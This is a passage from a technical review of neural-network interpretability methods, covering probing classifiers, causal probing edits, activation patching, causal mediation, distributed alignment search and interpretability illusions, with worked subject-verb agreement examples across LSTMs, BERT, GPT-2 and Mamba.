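Edits towards the "both" structure using a three-layer distance probe made plural verbs more likely in a 24-layer BERT when applied at layers 6 to 14, among others. Depth probes also decoded the structure well, but edits based on them had no consistent effect. The multi-layer distance probes worked better than the linear one, which is evidence against always preferring the simplest classifier.

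Tucker and colleagues then tested a version of BERT trained to answer questions. Probes could decode sentence structure from it too, but editing that structure had only small and inconsistent effects on its answers. They suggest that this model may not use the information, but acknowledge that the result doesn't prove it.

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues used a similar approach outside language, in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a Transformer on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, then edited its activations until their probes decoded a different board position. The model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board.

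### Correlated features

All of these edits rely on the probe's directions matching the feature they are supposed to represent. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the directions often don't match, because a probe also picks up features that merely correlate with its target. They prove that this can happen even when the target's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. The training in their proof rewards a wider gap between the two classes, and using a correlated feature as well can widen that gap.

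Suppose a network predicting verb agreement has a state with two coordinates, *s* for the subject's number and *n* for the last noun's. Its log-odds of "are" equal 3*s*, so they don't depend on *n*. If the two nouns usually have the same number in the training text, a probe for the last noun's number may put some weight on *s* as well as *n*, with weights such as (1, 2).

Suppose the state after "The keys to the cabinets" is (1, 3). Projecting out the probe's direction changes the state to (−0.4, 0.2) and lowers the log-odds of "are" from 3 to −1.2. The network now predicts "is", and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses the last noun's number. In a space of 768 dimensions, removing a random direction would rarely lower the log-odds this much, so the random control would not reveal the mistake.

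Kumar and colleagues produced such false alarms in trained networks, for concepts other than agreement. They trained classifiers on data where a concept never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it, and then removed the concept with INLP. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words like "no" and "never". Whenever this concept correlated with the right answer in the data given to INLP, removing it eventually lowered the classifier's accuracy to chance. In amnesic probing, this drop would have counted as evidence that the classifier used the concept.

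Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, reply that the most serious faults are in erasure, not in causal probing in general. They tested edits to BERT's representation of the subject's number, using Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, and trained separate classifiers to check the results. Completeness is how fully an edit changes the subject's number, as measured by these classifiers, and selectivity is how little it changes the number of the last noun. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. The table gives the scores for the last layer, where 1 is perfect. RLACE is another linear erasure method, and FGSM is a gradient edit that uses a classifier with a hidden layer.

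| Edit | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reversal | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reversal | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep also changed nearly all of BERT's verbs from the correct form to the incorrect one. In layers 1 to 9, gradient edits were the most reliable. Canby and colleagues suspect that erasure scores badly because no English sentence corresponds to its result. Reversing the number of "boy" gives a state like that for "boys", but erasing it would leave a noun without a number, which English doesn't have.

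The measure may be unfair to erasure, however. In the earlier network B, which marks only plurals, projecting out the stored value leaves 0 for every sentence, so the state no longer contains any information about number. A classifier trained on the original states would confidently label all the erased states as singular. Canby and colleagues count an erasure as complete only if the classifier gives singular and plural equal probability, so this one would score zero. The score does reflect a real problem, since the network would now output "is" every time, even though no information about number remains.

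The objection about correlated features also applies to reversal. In the example with *s* and *n*, reversing the last noun's number with the same probe and $\alpha = 2$ turns (1, 3) into (−1.8, −2.6). The verb changes from "are" to "is", as it would if the network made the verb agree with the last noun. AlterRep's selectivity of 0.72 suggests that real reversals have side effects of this kind.

Mean projection and LEACE don't solve this problem either, although they pass the random control. If the two nouns have the same number in 80% of sentences, the subject's number alone predicts the last noun's number with 80% accuracy. A method that removes all linear information about the last noun's number must therefore also alter the state's information about the subject's number.

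Balancing the training sentences avoids this problem. Suppose the state is (*s*, *n*), where *s* is the subject's number and *n* is the last noun's, each +1 for plural and −1 for singular. If the two match in 80% of sentences, the average state for a plural last noun differs from that for a singular one by (1.2, 2), so mean projection would damage *s*. If they match in half, the difference is (0, 2), and projecting it out leaves *s* alone. Canby and colleagues balanced the sentences for the classifiers that checked their edits, but deliberately left the correlation in the data used to make the edits, because researchers can't always remove it. For number agreement, they can remove it by using templates to generate as many sentences like "The keys to the cabinet" as like "The keys to the cabinets".

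## Copying activations from one sentence into another

A matched pair of sentences can also supply the edit itself. The network reads "The boy near the cars" and "The boys near the cars", and the researcher copies some of its activations from the plural sentence into the singular one. If the copied values hold the subject's number and the network uses them, its preference should shift from "greets" towards "greet". Researchers call this activation patching, and *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as three runs:

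1. The network reads the source sentence, "The boys near the cars", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. The network reads the base sentence, "The boy near the cars", without any edit.
3. It reads the base sentence again. At one chosen word, the researcher overwrites some activations with the stored ones, and the network runs on as usual.

Let $\ell$ be the log-odds of "greet" over "greets". A common score is the share of the difference between the two sentences that the copy transfers:

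$$r = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{base}}}{\ell_{\text{source}} - \ell_{\text{base}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the copy changed nothing, and 1 means that the network now prefers "greet" as strongly as it does after "The boys near the cars".

Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) edited hidden states using a classifier's weights to set the direction of the change and its error to set the distance. Patching needs no classifier, because the source sentence determines both. The network also produced every copied value while reading a real sentence. The experiment works equally well in reverse, copying activations from the "boy" sentence into the "boys" sentence, which tests whether the network can be pushed towards the wrong verb as well as the right one. However, patching transfers everything that differs between the two sentences, so they should differ only in the subject's number.

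### Why copying the whole state is uninformative

In a recurrent network, some patches succeed whatever the network has learned. If $h_t$ and $c_t$ stand for the hidden and cell states of all layers after word $t$, the next state is

$$(h_{t+1}, c_{t+1}) = F(h_t, c_t, x_{t+1}),$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the next word. Nothing else from the past enters the computation. Suppose the researcher copies all 2,600 numbers of the Gulordava network's state from "The boys" into the run that has just read "The boy". The network then reads "near the cars" exactly as it would have after "The boys", and $r$ is 1. It would also be 1 in a network with random weights. The patch amounts to swapping the beginning of the sentence, which a test on outputs can do without touching the activations.

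Copying the second layer's entire hidden state just before the verb is no more informative, because the output layer reads nothing else.

In a Transformer, later words can still access the vectors of earlier ones, so the latest hidden state may not hold everything relevant to the network's behaviour. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) tests whether it does by replacing that one vector with one from a source sequence. If the network then continues as it would have after the source sequence, the vector holds everything relevant. An LSTM's full state always passes this test, because the network has no other access to earlier words.

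Copying the state is therefore informative only when the copy is partial. The first layer of a two-layer LSTM receives no input from the second, so copying its hidden and cell states right after the subject makes it continue exactly as it would in the source sentence. The second layer keeps the state it computed from "boy", but its input now comes from a first layer whose state was computed from "boys". The score measures how much information about grammatical number still passes from the first layer to the second after the subject. If the second layer stores the number at the subject and then closes its input gates, this patch should have little effect, and copying only the second layer's states should have nearly the full effect of copying both layers.

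### Patching the number units

The number units found by Lakretz and colleagues illustrate what a smaller patch can reveal beyond deletion. Unit 988 is active after singular subjects and unit 776 after plural ones, and each is near zero otherwise. In the table, the base sentence is "The boy near the cars", and the researcher copies hidden values just before the verb. The table uses invented contributions to the log-odds of "greet". Unit 988 contributes −1.5 when active, unit 776 contributes +1.5 when active, and all other units together contribute +0.5 because the last noun is "cars".

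| Copied from "The boys near the cars" | Unit 988 | Unit 776 | Other units | Log-odds of "greet" | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Unit 988 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unit 776 | −1.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both units | 0 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +2.0 | 1 |
| All other units | −1.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |

Setting unit 776 to zero would change nothing here, but copying its plural value changes the verb, which agrees with the results of Lu and colleagues.

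The last row is misleading on its own. The other units include the short-range ones, which at this point in the sentence store the grammatical number of "cars". Both sentences contain "cars", so copying these units replaces one plural value with another. Testing them requires a pair in which that noun's number differs, such as "The boy near the car" and "The boy near the cars".

Unit 1150, which helps set the number units' gates, has the same problem. Its activity tracks sentence structure, which the two sentences share, so copying it from one to the other should have almost no effect even if the unit is essential. It would be better to copy its activity from a position just after a verb, where it turns negative. Copying that value into the base sentence right before "cars" should open the number units' input gates and let in some information about the attractor's number.

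The researcher also has to choose whether to copy a unit's hidden value or its cell value. Just before the verb, only the hidden value can affect the prediction. At the subject, the cell value matters more because the next cell value builds on it directly. A hidden value copied there can affect later predictions only through the gates and candidate values at the next step.

### Causal mediation and agreement in GPT-2

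Researchers began patching single neurons in language models through causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly but also cause headaches for which patients take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated a network's neurons as intermediate steps between cause and effect, like the aspirin. They cite the 2018 LSTM edit as an earlier causal approach and say theirs differs by measuring direct and indirect effects.

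Their subject was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect is the relative change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. For a neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the sentence, set that neuron to the value it had with "man", and calculated the relative change again. This is activation patching with a different score. For a single sentence, the two scores are related by

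$$r = \frac{\ln(1 + \text{indirect effect})}{\ln(1 + \text{total effect})}.$$

Indirect effects therefore don't necessarily sum to the total effect. In the number-unit example, the two units together account for the whole effect of about 19, but each unit's indirect effect is about 3.5.

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the method to number agreement. Their study is the most direct continuation of the LSTM work. They cite the interventions of Giulianelli and colleagues, Lakretz and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues, and built their sentences by adding relative clauses to Lakretz's templates. They tested Transformers, mainly GPT-2 in five sizes. The edit switched the subject between singular and plural.

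When the verb came directly after its subject, total effects ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000. For a single sentence, a total effect of 1,000 corresponds to odds of roughly 32 to 1 for the correct verb, taking the geometric mean over the singular and plural versions. Attractors lowered the effects and adverbs raised them.

Finlayson and colleagues then patched one neuron at a time and averaged the indirect effects of the strongest 5% in each layer. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effects kept growing towards the top layers. When even one word separated them, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to about zero. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms, which they compare with the LSTM's short-range and long-range units.

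The resemblance is suggestive but loose. Lakretz and colleagues could trace a stored value through particular gates, whereas the evidence here is two curves with different shapes. A low curve may also reflect redundancy, just as a small effect from deleting a single unit can. XLNet, a Transformer trained on many different word orders, showed the same pattern for all the sentence types.

GPT-2 also had higher odds for the correct verb after plural subjects than after singular ones, in every structure. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that plural verbs are its default, and they cite *Analysing Neural Language Models* as finding the same default in LSTMs. But that study found a singular default, so the two kinds of network seem to have different defaults.

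### Interchange interventions and learned directions

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) arrived at the same operation by asking whether a network follows a particular algorithm. They call it an interchange intervention in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They cite the 2018 LSTM edit and follow Hupkes and colleagues' arithmetic study in checking a network's states against an algorithm's variables.

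Their BERT model judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word. The proposed algorithm finds the relation between the two differing words (for example, flowers are plants) and reverses it if the sentence contains "not". If BERT stores that relation in some vector, copying the vector from another example should change the answer exactly when the two examples have different relations. At the most promising location, the researchers ran about seven million swaps, one for every pair of examples. The largest set in which every swap produced the answer the algorithm predicts contained 98 of the 2,678 examples. That is far more than expected by chance, but it supports the algorithm for only a small part of the data. Classifiers had detected the relation at 34 of the 36 locations.

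*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* found a similar contrast on harder sentences. Classifiers could read the relation between two noun phrases almost everywhere in BERT, but swapping activations had the expected effect at only a few places. Geiger and colleagues also tested a bidirectional LSTM and found little evidence that it used the algorithm, which is unsurprising because it solved only 46% of the problems.

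These swaps copied whole vectors. To copy only the part that lies along a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher can use

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, v.$$

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show why this can be necessary. Their example network outputs "true" only if both its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units each mix the inputs, through a 20-degree rotation. The inputs (0, 1) give hidden values of (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). The network outputs "true" if the hidden values sum to more than 1.8.

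The network has a separate record of the first input, but it is spread across both units, so copying one unit can miss it. Copying the first unit from (1, 1) into (0, 1) gives a sum of 1.54, and the answer stays "false". Copying along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives the full state (0.60, 1.28), and the answer changes to "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by gradient descent, adjusting them until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm requires. In recurrent networks trained to count objects, *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables* found that copying single units was less effective than DAS. But unlike plain patching, DAS reintroduces a trained component, which can fit the data in unintended ways.

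The introduction to the DAS paper traces the operation to the mediation studies and the group's own work, and does not mention any of the LSTM agreement studies. Those studies influenced DAS at most indirectly, through papers such as that of Finlayson and colleagues.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

Intervening on directions in the hidden state may not be enough in a recurrent network. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. They chose GRUs over LSTMs because a GRU has only one state to intervene on. They list the 2018 LSTM edit among earlier interventions.

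They first used a form of DAS to look for a separate set of directions for each position in the sequence, then for each pair of neighbouring positions. Neither method worked for the smallest networks. The table gives the percentage of edits after which the network produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for single positions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
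| Directions for neighbouring pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Magnitude | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The small networks still repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, so they must have stored the symbols somehow. Csordás and colleagues noticed that the networks' gates closed gradually, letting in each new symbol at a smaller scale than the one before. The resulting state resembles a decimal number, with the symbols 3, 5 and 2 stored as 3.52. No direction isolates the 5, but subtracting the 3 leaves 0.52, in which the 5 dominates. The network does something similar as it repeats the sequence, because it receives each symbol it produces as its next input and can then remove that symbol from the state.

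To change the 5 to a 7, one adds 0.1 × (7 − 5). The magnitude edit in the table works this way, with learned vectors for the symbols and a learned scale for each position. It also succeeds in the large networks, where edits to separate directions succeed too, so its success doesn't prove that a network stores symbols by magnitude alone. For the small networks, that conclusion also depends on the failed direction edits and the evidence from the gates.

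A failed linear patch, like a failed linear classifier, is thus weak evidence that a state lacks the information. This matters less for number agreement than for repeating sequences, because the Gulordava network can store a subject's number in one or two units. The 64-unit network that repeated sequences had to distinguish about 300 combinations of symbol and position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs can use such nonlinear codes too, but they tested only GRUs.

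Allowing any nonlinear edit would create the opposite problem, because a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a proof of this by Sutter and colleagues. The magnitude edit is more convincing because its form is so restricted.

### Patching in Mamba

Recurrence has returned to language modelling in state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) writes the update of one layer as

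$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t.$$

The state $s_t$ resembles an LSTM's cell state, with $A_t$ in place of the forget gate, $B_t$ in place of the input gate and $C_t$ in place of the output gate. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running vector for the current word. This vector belongs to one word, while $s_t$ compresses everything before that word. The whole-state argument therefore applies to the recurrent states of all layers together (plus the few recent inputs that Mamba's short convolutions keep), but not to the residual stream.

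Much of the patching work on Mamba applies methods from Transformer research to the residual stream or whole components, so it resembles the LSTM studies more than it builds on them. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) found that, as in Transformers, middle layers matter most at the last word of a fact's subject and later layers matter most at the end of the prompt. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), which blocks the flow of information between words instead of copying activations, also reports patterns that partly match those in Transformers.

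Mamba and Transformers seem to use different mechanisms on some other tasks. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) tested recall of pairs given earlier in the text. Mamba was nearly as accurate as a Transformer, but interventions indicated that the Transformer links the two members of a pair as it processes the text, whereas Mamba seems to compute the link only at the last state, in a single layer.

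*Refit the Probe* (2026) fine-tuned a small Mamba model on two formal tasks, tracking whether a count is odd or even and matching two kinds of brackets. Copying one late layer's output at the word where the model answers, with the earlier words unchanged, recovered 97.5% and 98.4% of the difference between two inputs. The paper concludes that this vector is nearly sufficient for the answer. But only one more block follows that layer, so the patch is close to copying an LSTM's last hidden state just before the verb. A high score shows that the model has gathered the information by then, but it gives little evidence of how the recurrent state carried it there.

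*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compared ways of choosing which groups of dimensions to copy in Mamba. Copying groups chosen with probes had an effect of 0.48 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.65 for groups chosen with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into separate features.

### Dormant pathways

A patch along a learned direction can change the verb through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. In an example adapted from Makelov and colleagues to subject-verb agreement, a network has three hidden units, and its log-odds of "are" over "is" are $2h_2 + h_3$. The first and third units are +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. The second is always zero, so the network relies entirely on the third to choose the verb. The table shows the effect of copying activations from a plural sentence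 into a singular one.

| What is copied | State afterwards | Log-odds of "are" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Third unit | (−1, 0, 1) | +1 |
| First and second units | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | +1 |

Editing along the direction (1, 1, 0) appears to work as well as editing the third unit, even though the direction doesn't include that unit. The first unit's value differs between the sentences, and the edit adds half of that difference to the second unit, which then affects the output for the first time. DAS could select this direction because its only criterion is whether the edit produces the right outputs.

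Makelov and colleagues propose removing the part of the direction that has no influence on the output and patching again. In this example, only the second unit remains. It is zero in both sentences, so the effect vanishes, showing that it was an illusion. Another check is to copy every unit involved, as in the table's third row, and compare the effects. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) applies this check to Makelov and colleagues' results on GPT-2, in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Patching a misleading direction in one layer component reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Patching the whole component gave −8% on the same scale, a small change in the opposite direction. But a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than whole-state patching, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove an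 illusion.

In an LSTM, the comparison fails if the researcher copies the full state, because this always transfers the verb and would appear to confirm even the direction (1, 1, 0). The first check still works.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups disagree mostly about how often the problem occurs and what to call it. The three-unit network shows that the right output does not guarantee the right mechanism.

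Copying whole units, such as 776 and 988, avoids this problem because a unit with the same value in both sentences keeps that value. But an unusual combination of copied and original values could still activate something dormant later in the computation.

### States that no sentence produces

Such combinations are common. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that patching, DAS and related edits often produce activations unlike those the network produces on real inputs. Some of these differences are harmless because they don't affect behaviour, but others activate hidden pathways in the network. The paper proposes a training penalty that keeps edited states closer to natural ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* points out that this penalty reduces divergence without targeting the harmful kind, and tests methods for detecting harmful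 divergence on cases where it is already known whether the divergence is harmful.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it is misleading. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a copy along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two states, but can still activate a dormant pathway. In the three-unit network, the misleading edit is half as long as that difference.

An ordinary-looking patch can put the network in an unnatural state. For example, copying only unit 776, the plural unit, from "The boys near the cars" into "The boy near the cars" leaves both it and the singular unit, 988, active. The two units normally suppress each other, so this combination was probably rare in training. If so, the score of 0.5 in the earlier example partly reflects how the network handles conflicting number signals. Copying both units leaves 988 near zero and 776 active, as after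 any clear plural subject, so the resulting verb is better evidence of what the two units normally do.
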